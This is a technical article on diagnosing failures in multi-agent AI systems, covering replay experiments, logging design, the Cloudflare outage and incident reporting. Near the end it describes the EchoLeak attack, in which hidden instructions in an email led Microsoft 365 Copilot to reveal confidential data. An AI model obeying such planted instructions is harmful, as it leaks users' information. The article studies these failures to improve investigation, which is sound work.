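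In one case, an agent saw that the slowest requests to a product catalogue had gone from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and reported that the code contained an artificial delay. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent had never opened it. In another case, an agent blamed a failed database connection on a wrong port number. It had confirmed that the connection failed, but hadn't checked which port the database used. The connection could also have failed because the database had stopped running.

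These agents did have some evidence, because an error message often goes with one particular fault. Guessing the usual cause can therefore be a good strategy, but it gives no warning when the error has a different cause. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the cases classed as easy, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, where overloads and network faults could leave every service looking healthy. Early stopping may not explain all of this drop, because the hard cases would be difficult for a thorough investigator as well.

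A model can collect more evidence when run inside a different program. Replacing GLM-5.1's simple loop of reasoning and tool calls with Codex, a program for running coding agents, raised the share of Train Ticket investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81%. The share with correct diagnoses rose less, from 55% to 67%. Models can also misinterpret complete evidence. In 21.7% of Online Boutique cases, Qwen3-14B, a small model, had complete evidence but gave the wrong answer.

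### When the investigation creates a symptom

Wang and colleagues also looked for recurring mistakes in the failed diagnoses, though they chose examples to show the variety of mistakes, not to measure how common each was. Agents often blamed the component with the loudest alerts. They sometimes treated a dead component's missing logs as needing no explanation, although the gap was the best clue available.

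An agent can add misleading evidence to the record by making a mistake in its own test. For example, it may check whether a service is reachable but use the wrong port. The service refuses the connection, and the agent treats the refusal as a symptom of the failure it is diagnosing. The refusal is real and will recur every time, so rechecking makes the evidence look stronger. To find the mistake, the agent would have to doubt its test and compare the port it tried with the port the service listens on.

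In the refund case, an engineer might query the register with an expired password, receive an error and conclude that the register was broken. The register's log would record the error with a timestamp after the refund, and a colleague who joined the investigation later might not know that the engineer's query had caused it.

### The attack that wasn't

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows how several accurate observations can support a false diagnosis. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. This account comes from the company's own report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, written by its chief executive (Prince, 2025).

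An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They saw errors and raised traffic at Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on. The whole network would recover and then fail again, which is very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which doesn't depend on Cloudflare's infrastructure, went down too. In the incident chat, engineers worried that this was the latest in a recent series of huge denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic.

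The status page's failure was a coincidence, but it must have seemed like especially convincing evidence of an attack. If the page had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by itself at that moment and a 1 in 5 chance of failing during an attack, its failure would multiply the odds of an attack by 200. The engineers would then have been right to take it seriously.

The real cause was a change to database permissions at 11:05. Cloudflare scores each visitor for signs of being a bot, using a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. After the change, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file grew past the 200-entry limit in the software that read it. Requests failed with errors on servers running the newer version of that software. The older version produced no errors but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

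The database change reached one part of the system at a time, so each run of the query produced a good or bad file depending on where it ran, and the network recovered or failed accordingly. The engineers seem to have been comparing an attack with an internal fault that would have failed steadily, without considering an internal fault that switched on and off. The recoveries made a steady fault less likely, so an attack seemed more likely. Similarly, ruling out the tool made the planner seem more likely to be at fault when the memory service wasn't on the list. In hindsight, the five-minute rhythm was evidence of an intermittent internal fault, because it matched the schedule on which Cloudflare rebuilt the file.

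Cloudflare's debugging systems added another symptom. They automatically attach extra information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that this used enough processor time to slow the network. An engineer who treated the slowness as a separate clue would have been investigating a side effect of the debugging.

The team first tried to repair Workers KV by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05, it let Workers KV and a login service bypass the failing software, and errors decreased. That improvement would also have been consistent with a fault in Workers KV itself, but Workers KV was failing only because of the upstream failure. Meanwhile, the change had reached every part of the database, so every new file was bad and the misleading recoveries stopped.

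By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the bot file had triggered the outage, although Prince doesn't say which observation first made them suspect it. At 14:24 they stopped creating new files and tested an old one, and the service recovered. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The recovery was better evidence than anything they had seen in the previous three hours, because replacing a file would not have stopped an attack.

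## What re-running an agent can show that its records cannot

An investigator can test a diagnosis of a failed agent much as Cloudflare's engineers tested theirs, by changing one thing and running the system again. Doing so can help even when the record is complete, since neuroscientists have shown with a computer chip and simulated circuits that complete recordings can also mislead.

### A chip with nothing hidden

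*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers fully understand this chip, so Jonas and Kording could check every finding against how it actually works. They simulated the chip running three video games, which gave them the state of every wire and of 3,510 transistors (the chip's switches).

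| Method | What it found | Why it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | They had no direct role in setting brightness, and the pattern probably came from different stages of the game |
| Compare transistors in pairs | Most pairs seemed almost independent | Treating 64 transistors as independent gave very wrong predictions of how they switched together |
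| Average the activity in each region | Each region had its own rhythms, much like a brain's | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past predicts another's activity | Several regions seemed to influence others | Some influences were real, but the test missed a real one in one game and linked two independent circuits in another |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some components matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

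Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were essential to two games, and 186 to only one. These transistors form simple general-purpose circuits, such as ones that add numbers, and presumably only one of the games needed those circuits to start. Someone who didn't know the chip might instead conclude that it contained "Donkey Kong transistors".

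Disabling a part gives causal evidence only that the system needs that part. If the shop in the refund example switched off its order register, no refund would go to order B, but none would go to order A either. To find out whether the register caused the failure, the shop would have to correct its output and leave everything else running.

### A false connection with every cell recorded

Das and Fiete (2020) showed in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* that a researcher can infer false connections even with unlimited data from every neuron. When the model used for inference didn't match how the circuit worked, the methods they tested tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but had no direct link.

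A variation on the earlier three-neuron circuit shows how a mismatch can do this. Neuron $h$ drives $a$ and $b$, which don't affect each other. This time the researcher records $h$ perfectly, but $a$ and $b$ respond only to whether $h$ is positive or negative:

$$a_t=\mathrm{sign}(h_{t-1})+e_t,\qquad b_t=\mathrm{sign}(h_{t-2})+f_t$$

The researcher fits a model in which $b$ rises in a straight line with both neurons, with coefficient $\alpha$ on $a$ and $\gamma$ on $h$. If $h$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, its covariance with its own sign is about 0.80, and the noise in $a$ has variance 0.25 as before. The coefficients then satisfy

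$$1.25\,\alpha+0.80\,\gamma=1,\qquad 0.80\,\alpha+\gamma=0.80$$

which gives $\alpha=0.59$, although the true effect of $a$ on $b$ is zero. A straight line can't reproduce a sudden jump, so $h$ accounts for only part of its own influence on $b$. The activity of $a$ contains the same jump, so the model credits $a$ with the rest. If the researcher puts the sign of $h$ into the model instead of $h$ itself, $\alpha$ falls to zero.

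Das and Fiete suggested analysing activity recorded while a simple suppressive input pushes the circuit far from its usual state. In a strongly connected circuit, many neurons rise and fall together, and disrupting that shared activity could make their influences easier to tell apart. They proposed this to reduce the error and didn't claim that it would always remove it.

Intervening can't make up for every mismatch between a model and the system it describes, though. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* includes a simulated decision circuit that can settle into either of two states. A linear model merged the two states into one, even when trained on data from direct interventions. A nonlinear model trained on the same kind of data recovered both. Diagnosing agents has a similar risk, because a method that assumes a single faulty step will identify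 only one even if the failure required two.

### Replaying the refund

Suppose an engineer at the shop suspects the memory. The engineer restores everything the agents depended on, including the conversation and the databases, to its state just after the memory returned R-1. The engineer then replaces R-1 with R-2 and lets the agents run every later step afresh, with a stand-in for the refund tool so that no money moves.

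A single replay proves little, because a language model can make different choices from the same input. The engineer also needs a control, which restores the same state but leaves R-1 in place. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Reference from memory | Replays | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| R-1 (control) | 40 | 30 |
| R-2 | 40 | 4 |

The change reduces the failure rate from 75% to 10%. An approximate 95% interval for the reduction is

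$$0.75-0.10\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{40}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{40}}\;=\;0.65\pm0.16$$

or between 49 and 81 percentage points. The outdated reference clearly matters, though the control also shows that the agents avoid the wrong refund a quarter of the time without any help. Five replays of each kind would have been much less informative. If four control runs failed and only one changed run did, the result would look just as dramatic, but when five of ten runs fail and the change has no effect, chance produces a split at least that uneven 21% of the time.

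Real agents vary enough to make this a practical problem. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs of web-browsing agents three times each, with the same settings and the model's randomness set to zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. A developer who had edited a prompt before one of those failed repeats could easily have blamed the edit.

Replay can also separate causes that leave identical records. If the investigator makes the same change to two runs $a$ and $b$ that share a view, the new runs $a'$ and $b'$ may look different:

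$$g(a)=g(b)\quad\text{but}\quad g(a')\neq g(b')$$

For example, the shop could replace the order register with a verified copy. If the memory's reference was outdated, this changes nothing. If the reference was right but the register listed it under the wrong order, the refund now goes to order A.

Repeating the memory lookup with content recording turned on can supply a missing field, as long as the entry has not changed since the failed run.

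### Why the control matters

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested this kind of comparison in a simulated retailer's back office. They collected 62 failures that small models made repeatedly and showed each one to 13 more or less advanced models. Each model chose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The score for replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ at step $t$ was

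$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac{\text{successes with }a'}{5}-\frac{\text{successes with }a_t}{5}$$

The best score, averaged over all the failures, was 51.3 percentage points, with an interval from 40 to 63. When Canale and Soulis restarted the agent at random steps with its own action, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a control, those recoveries would have counted in favor of a diagnosis.

The control, in which the agent repeats its own action, has to start at the same step as the change. In one 44-step run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Most of the models replaced the email at step 43. For seven of them, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five when it repeated its own action. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42 instead, and all five continuations failed. The agent's own action at that step had led to success in three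 of five, so the change seems to have made things worse.

Five continuations still leave a lot of uncertainty about any single failure. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose every failure a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of cases, and its scores for individual failures differed by an average of 21 points. Its overall score changed by only 3.5 points.

### Results from other replay methods

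In TraceElephant, replay improved diagnosis only slightly. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o propose up to three suspect steps from the complete trace. They replayed each run to a suspect step, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and watched the next three steps. Accuracy in naming the right step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures, and accuracy in naming the right agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

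The small gain is weak evidence of what replay could achieve. The method could only choose among GPT-4o's suspects, so it couldn't recover an origin missing from that list. Chen and colleagues also deliberately stopped each replay before the end of the task, because they had found that many failures came from the system's design, so fixing one step often wouldn't rescue the run. But their labels mark the step at which failure became inevitable, and replaying only three more steps can't establish which step that was.

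*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to test diagnoses. It divided each failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and had a model guess what went wrong in each attempt. The model then rewrote the plan or an instruction, and the agents resumed from that point three times. A guess counted as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. It counted as refuted if the agents usually followed the new instruction but made little or no extra progress.

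| Source of the tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the model had guessed that the web-browsing agent failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file in the original run, and when instructed to open it in the re-run, it did so and still failed. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. For example, the web-browsing agent had no way to jump to the bottom of a page. After Ma and colleagues added that ability and improved the handling of PDF files, the method could solve three of these cases.

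The rule for validating a guess doesn't take account of the agents' chance of recovering unaided. If that chance were 27.7%, as in Canale and Soulis's random restarts, a useless edit would pass with probability

$$3(0.277)^2(0.723)+(0.277)^3\approx 19\%$$

which is more than the share of guesses validated on either set of Who&When tasks. The real chance may be much lower. Luan and colleagues restarted failed tasks on Magentic-One, the system Ma and colleagues used for these tests, and only 8.8% succeeded even once in three attempts. Unedited replays from the same points would have shown how much of the success to credit to the edits.

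Luan and colleagues also tried targeted repairs. They used rules and a language model to flag a suspicious step, replayed the run up to it, and added an instruction suited to that type of error. A single repair attempt per failure fixed 20.2% of their 536 failures, while up to three complete restarts fixed 6.9%. Intervening at a random step without the evidence about the error fixed 3.7%, so the gain didn't come from replay alone. The experiment doesn't show how much came from choosing the right step and how much from the tailored instruction.

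*AgenTracer* (2025) uses replay to produce training data for a small model that diagnoses traces. It corrects steps in failed runs to find the decisive error, and it inserts faults into successful runs so that the origin of the error is already known. This produced more than 2,000 labelled examples. Chen and colleagues found no runnable code for the method, and their own version didn't match its reported accuracy.

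*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis. It picks a suspect step, tries a repair there, and treats a change in the outcome as evidence about where the error was. It also has two useful controls, a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the controls used a different randomness setting from the main replays, and that Lin and colleagues didn't report how closely the replays matched the original runs.

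### Early steps and joint causes

The simplest kind of replay has the agent decide again from a chosen step, with nothing changed. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that this can make an irrelevant early step look like the cause of the failure.

Suppose a failed run has three steps. Step 1 has no effect on the outcome, the agent makes a bad decision at step 2 in 60% of runs, and step 3 carries out that decision. Restarting at step 3 always leads to failure, because the bad decision has already happened. Restarting at step 2 leads to failure 60% of the time, and so does restarting at step 1, because the agent then repeats step 2 as well. Shah therefore chooses the latest step from which a restart still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2.

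In the refund run, that rule would select step 5, the last safeguard rather than the origin of the error, because the payments agent could still notice the mismatch there. Repeating the memory lookup wouldn't show that the memory is at fault either, since it returns R-1 every time. To test a component that always gives the same wrong output, the investigator has to replace the output.

The refund also happened only because of two mistakes, the outdated reference and the missed comparison. Shah simulated a similar failure, in which a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent repeats it. Repeating either step while keeping the other mistake therefore lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, or by 70 percentage points. The two separate effects add up to 140 points, but repeating both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91 points,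 to 9%.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit, resolves the double counting by averaging over the order in which the steps are repeated. A step accounts for 70 points if the agent repeats it first and 21 points if second, so each step's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.70+0.21)=0.455$$

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. That agreement is encouraging, but Shah validated the method only on two small artificial systems with known causes.

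### When the replay is not the same run

A replay can go wrong because the investigator failed to restore something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this with 24 saved states from a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

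Comparing the copies with one another couldn't have revealed the problem, because they all had the same gap. Checking only the final result would also have missed it, since the grade was the same in every case. A fixed program chose the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a gap would affect a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing unedited replays with the original run and reporting how often they agree. They found no report of this measurement for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

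An edit can also leave the conversation inconsistent with the rest of the system. If the engineer writes R-2 into the conversation but the memory service still holds R-1, a second lookup will return R-1. Where new text appears also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a model's wrong claim and presented the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An investigator who inserts a correction as a user message therefore changes both the information and its apparent source.

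A replay of an old failure may test a newer model, because providers update hosted models. Investigators couldn't replay the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. Canale and Soulis note that teams can keep a fixed version of a model whose weights they can download. Even an unchanged hosted model with its randomness set to zero can give different outputs to the same input, because providers process requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

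Outside services change as well. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia responded normally to the original agent but rejected the replay's request with a "too many requests" error. Using recorded responses avoids this problem up to the step that the investigator changes. After that, the agent may request something it didn't request in the original run. For example, a recorded response showing that R-1 belongs to order B contains no information about R-2.

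Even so, replaying the recorded beginning of a run reproduces a failure more reliably than starting again. In Luan and colleagues' tests, a replay up to the failing step reproduced the same failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a complete restart. The advantage was 9.8 percentage points when two or three recorded steps came before the failing step, and 25.7 points when there were at least nine.

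### When several repairs work

A successful repair shows that the change can prevent the failure, but other changes might also prevent it. The shop could prevent the wrong refund by correcting the memory, by making the payments agent compare the orders, or by using the order number in the customer's message. Even if all three worked in replay, the results wouldn't identify which step introduced the fault.

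Canale and Soulis make the same distinction between an effective intervention and a root cause. If an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can make the run succeed. In their tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose which step to change, and still scored 28.1 when it had to change the last one. Some of those failures consisted of a missing final action, but in others the late change may have corrected the result without correcting the earlier mistake that caused it.

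The opposite problem occurs when two faults can each cause the failure alone. If the shop's memory and register were both wrong, the refund might still go to order B after an engineer corrected only the memory. The engineer could then wrongly conclude that the memory was fine. Canale and Soulis report that five of their 62 failures persisted after every model's repair, and they suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes that no single action can fix.

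A repair can also count as a success without solving the problem. In one task in Luan and colleagues' study, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They couldn't get the observations from the web pages they retrieved. After a complete restart, they still didn't have the data but answered 30%, acknowledging that the figure relied on general historical patterns. The automatic checker accepted the answer, so the run counted as a success.

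Requiring staff approval for every refund could likewise prevent the wrong refund in every replay while leaving R-1 in the memory. The engineer could check for this by replaying a different task that uses the same entry, such as changing a delivery address.

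## Which records make a diagnosis trustworthy

A team has to decide what its agent will record before it knows which failures it will need to explain. The decision is easier if the team starts from the claims it wants to be able to support, because each claim needs different records.

| Claim | Records it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The run failed | A check of the outcome against the task's requirements | Zhu and Pu: models detected almost every failure even with most of the text removed |
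| It failed in a certain way | The required and actual outcomes, and details that separate one type of fault from another | Zhu and Pu: scores for naming the type ranged from 40 to 88 without decision content |
| The fault began at a certain step | Which component acted, what it chose, what that choice referred to, and what the task required | Zhu and Pu: the right step in 86.1% to 100% of cases with these fields, and in none without the choices |
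| A certain safeguard should have stopped it | The safeguard's instructions and complete input | Chen and colleagues: the right step in 30% of cases with complete traces and 19% without the inputs |
| Changing a step would have prevented it | A saved state, and repeated replays with and without the change | Canale and Soulis: agents recovered unaided in 27.7% of random restarts, so one successful replay proves little |

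Chen and colleagues' labels mark the step at which failure became inevitable. That step is often a missed check, so their results belong in the safeguard row.

### A compact set of fields

Models given only four of Zhu and Pu's seven groups of fields (identity, decision content, provenance and check results) identified the right origin step in 86.1% to 100% of faulty runs, depending on the model. With all seven groups, the range was 40.3% to 100%.

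In the refund run, an investigator could use these four groups to trace the failed check back to the memory. The register's list shows that R-1 was the wrong reference, and the other fields show that the memory was the first component to select it. The investigator doesn't need timings, token counts or replies from the refund tool.

Without the identity fields, accuracy with this set fell to between 5.6% and 61.8%. The drop is surprisingly large, because the step numbers were still visible and an investigator can find the first step that contains R-1 without knowing which component produced it. Part of the drop may be due to the answer format, which required models to name a component along with the step. A model that could find only the step may not have answered.

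The four groups are a good starting list, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the minimum, even for this benchmark. Seven groups allow 128 combinations, and Zhu and Pu tested 11. For instance, they didn't try the compact set without the check results. Removing the check results from the full trace left accuracy between 39.6% and 99.3%, almost the same range as before, so three groups might have been enough. On new runs from the same generator, the compact set's lowest score was 76.4%, about ten points lower than on the original runs.

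The compact set also suits the benchmark's faults. Each one involves a component selecting a wrong reference, so a record of the selected references is bound to be useful. The set couldn't show whether the payments agent had ignored the customer's request or never received it, because it leaves out the group of records that includes inputs.

Every version of the trace listed every step in order, so a team whose agent's memory emits no span would have to add one before the choice of fields could matter.

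### Choosing where to log

Developers usually decide what to log by judgement, and they often change their minds. *Log20* (Zhao, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2017) examined the history of three large data-processing systems with a total of 14,863 logging statements. It found 28,821 revisions that changed only the logging. Of these, 21,642 added statements, which suggests that developers often learn what they need to record after something has gone wrong. In one case, developers turned off by default some messages logged inside a frequently repeated loop. Another developer asked for them back because they had helped debug load problems for years.

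Log20 is a program that makes this choice automatically. Its name comes from the game of twenty questions, because each logging statement is like a yes-or-no question about which route the program took through its code. A good set of statements leaves little uncertainty about the route. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of route $x$, and let $p(L_x)$ be the combined probability of all the routes that would leave the same log as $x$. The uncertainty that remains with a set of statements $S$ is

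$$H_S=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p(L_x)}$$

This quantity is called entropy, and its unit is the bit. Each bit corresponds to a doubling of the number of equally likely possibilities. If $w_b$ is the average number of lines that statement $b$ prints per request, and $W$ is the most that the developer will accept, the problem is to

$$\text{minimise } H_S\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{b\in S}w_b\le W$$

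The same calculation works for causes of failure. These are the four histories that could lie behind the shortened refund table:

| What went wrong | Memory returned | Register received | Register returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memory entry was outdated | R-1 | R-1 | Order B |
| The support agent passed on the wrong reference | R-2 | R-1 | Order B |
| The register's entry was wrong | R-2 | R-2 | Order B |
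| The payments agent entered the wrong order | R-2 | R-2 | Order A |

If all four are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. Recording what the memory returned separates the first history from the other three and leaves

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3\approx 1.19 \text{ bits}$$

Recording what the register received and returned leaves only the first two histories indistinguishable, so $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2=0.5$ bits of uncertainty remain. Recording both components removes that uncertainty. A shop that can record only one component should therefore choose the register, even though the fault in this run was in the memory.

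Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a real program. A single write request in HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines, passes through an average of 1,402 distinct blocks of code, and each block may or may not get a log statement. Log20 approximates the solution by considering the blocks with the lowest logging overhead first and keeping the best set found so far for each overhead limit. This can miss the best combination, but it came within 0.0001 bits of the optimum in a test small enough to compute the optimum exactly.

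The first few log statements help the most. On HDFS, logging fewer than two lines per request reduced the uncertainty from 6.41 bits to 0.91, or from about 85 equally likely routes to about two. Log20 also provided as much information as the developers' default logs while printing 0.22 lines per request instead of 3.87.

This efficiency made little difference to diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues examined 41 real HDFS failures and judged that Log20's statements would have helped with 28, compared with 27 for the developers' statements at the same overhead. In 22 of the 28 cases, a helpful statement was in code that normal traffic had never run, where Log20 records enough to reconstruct the execution path regardless of the overhead limit. Only the other six depended entirely on statements chosen by the optimisation.

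In one of the failures that Log20 missed, the developers' log had included the size of a file block, which was critical to the diagnosis. Log20 put a statement in the same place but left out the size because the program never used it to choose a route. Similarly, the shop's program runs the same code whether the memory returns R-1 or R-2, so a tool that only distinguishes routes would have no reason to record the reference. An agent team should therefore measure uncertainty about causes, as in the refund table, although the result is only as good as the list of causes.

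In another failure, one HDFS server never called a function that was supposed to clear a cache. Log20's message from that function was missing from the log, which pointed to the error. An investigator can draw a conclusion from a missing message only after confirming that the log statement was active and that the log is complete.

Other researchers have tried to learn from existing code where log statements belong. *Using Deep Learning to Generate Complete Log Statements* (2022) describes earlier methods that use association rules to place error messages after branches, or use the topics of a piece of code to decide whether it needs a log. A method that learns from developers' existing log statements may also learn their omissions. If few developers log what an agent's memory returned, the method has few examples of such logging to learn from.

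### What an outside investigator needs

A company's own engineers can add a log and wait for the next failure. A regulator or an independent investigator depends on what the company kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three classes of information for such investigations, and distinguish what an incident report should contain from what the company should keep in case investigators ask:

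| Class | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the program around it, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, settings, links to public documentation | Design and training documents, a log of changes, a secure way to examine the system |
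| Tool information | What each tool does, its version, what access it requires | Each call and its result, errors, the tool's state before, during and after use |

They connect each class to the causes it can reveal. A log of changes could show that the shop had rewritten the payments agent's instructions the day before the refund. Tool information matters when an agent behaves oddly because of something it couldn't do. In one of their examples, a support agent normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice, but sometimes skips this and gives generic advice because the order system has limited the number of requests. An investigator who reads only the advice might blame the model, but the tool's error would show that the request limit was the cause.

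Ezell and colleagues didn't measure how much each record improves a diagnosis, and they say their list of causes is incomplete. Their framework is broader than Zhu and Pu's set, which covers little beyond the activity logs, but it has less experimental support. A team could use the framework to list the records it might need, then run controlled tests to decide which ones to keep at all times.

Replay requires a good trace and, according to Ezell and colleagues, the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system, the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are), the random seeds and the same running environment. For the refund run, the shop would also need the contents of the memory and the register at step 2. Instead of copying both databases for every run, it could keep each entry's old values and the time of each change. An engineer could then look up what R-1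 pointed to on the day of the run. The team should also check that an unedited replay behaves like the original, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend.

### Testing the records on known faults

A team can test whether its records are good enough by deliberately causing failures. Zhu and Pu's design is a useful model, and a smaller version would suit a single system.

One engineer inserts faults into a test copy of the agent and writes down where each one starts. Colleagues then diagnose the failures without seeing those notes. The faults should come in groups that share a task and a visible symptom but have different origins. For the refund agent, one run might have an outdated memory entry and another a wrong entry in the register. The engineer should also include healthy runs and faults in components that emit no spans. For those faults, the right answer is that the trace doesn't determine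 the origin.

The test has to use the logging settings of the live system, including its redaction, sampling and deletion rules. With full recording turned on, the test would measure only how well the team diagnoses failures when it has more detail than the live system records. The inserted faults must not leave marks that real failures wouldn't, such as a test account's name.

Before anyone attempts a diagnosis, the engineer can compare the records within each group. If two runs with different origins have the same record, apart from incidental details like times and run identifiers, the records are missing a field.

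For the remaining runs, accuracy alone is a poor score. Suppose two investigators each diagnose 100 faulty runs whose records do determine the origin:

| Investigator | Right origin | Wrong origin | Declined to name one | Accuracy | Right when naming an origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55% | 92% |

The first investigator is more accurate overall but would send engineers to repair the wrong component 40 times. The second would do so only five times but would ask for more evidence 40 times. Most teams would prefer the second. A team should therefore count correct answers, wrong answers and needless abstentions separately, much as Zhu and Pu do. It needs all three figures because an investigator who always declined to answer would never name a wrong origin.

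A small test can detect a bad problem but can't rule out a moderate one. If investigators name no wrong origins in 30 runs, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, because a 10% rate would produce such a clean result about 4% of the time:

$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$$

Repeating the test without one group of fields shows what that group contributes. Doing this with models is fairly inexpensive. Zhu and Pu estimate that repeating their entire experiment, with five models and thousands of cases for each, would cost about $2,400.

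The main weakness is that engineers insert only the faults they can think of. They can reduce this weakness by reusing faults from past incidents and asking someone outside the team to choose others. Even so, a poor result is much stronger evidence of inadequate records than a good result is of adequate ones.

### Reporting what the records leave open

An investigator may have to write a report before the evidence is enough to establish the cause. Ezell and colleagues give an example in their analysis of EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything.

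Using only public information, Ezell and colleagues write that Copilot's safeguards didn't filter the malicious email, but they add that the design of those safeguards isn't public. They leave open whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They list the records investigators would need to take the diagnosis further, including the email, the prompts, the model's reasoning, and the changes Microsoft made afterwards.

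The same approach for the refund, using only the shortened trace, would give a report like this:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Established | The shop refunded order B, and the task required a refund on order A |
| Ruled out | The refund tool choosing the order itself, because the trace shows that it received order B |
| Missing | The text of the model calls, and what the memory and the register received and returned; the logging settings removed them |
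| Causes still possible | An outdated memory entry, a wrong reference from the support agent, a wrong register entry, a wrong order from the payments agent, or a component outside the trace |
| Evidence that would narrow them down | The memory's stored entry and its history, the register's list, a replay with full recording |
| Safe action for now | Have the program compare the order in every refund with the one the customer named |

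The report should give the reason for each gap, because some gaps can still be filled. If a privacy filter removed text, a restricted store may still hold a copy, but text that nobody recorded is gone. If the investigator ranks the remaining causes, the report should also give the basis for the ranking. "Outdated entries caused six of our last eight wrong refunds" is a good reason to check the memory first, but it describes earlier runs, not this one.

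The team can act before the diagnosis is complete. Comparing the orders would stop the wrong refund whichever of the listed causes was responsible. It wouldn't remove R-1 from the memory, though, so the report should stay open until someone has checked that entry.

### Weighing coverage against cost and privacy

The time it takes to write a log is rarely a serious obstacle for an agent. Zhao and colleagues measured about 1.5 microseconds for a standard logging statement, while a model call typically takes seconds. Storage is a bigger problem, partly because each model call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If a run makes $n$ calls and each adds $k$ tokens to the conversation, storing every complete input takes

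$$k+2k+\dots+nk=\frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}\ \text{tokens}$$

If a run makes 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, storing the full input of every call takes 1,275,000 tokens, although the run contains only 50,000 tokens of distinct text. A team can instead store each message once and record which messages went into each call, in what order. This preserves the same inputs in about a twenty-fifth of the space, as long as the program stores a new copy whenever it shortens or rewrites a message.

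A team that still can't keep everything has to choose which runs to keep in full. The usual policies would have treated the refund run very differently:

| Policy | Would the text of the refund run survive? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every run | Yes, until the storage period ends | The cost, and a large collection of sensitive text |
| Keep a random 1% of runs | Probably not | Most individual failures leave nothing to read |
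| Keep runs in which a tool reports an error | No, because every tool succeeded | Misses failures in which each step seems to work |
| Keep runs that fail the final check | Yes | Misses whatever the check doesn't test, and keeps no healthy runs for comparison |

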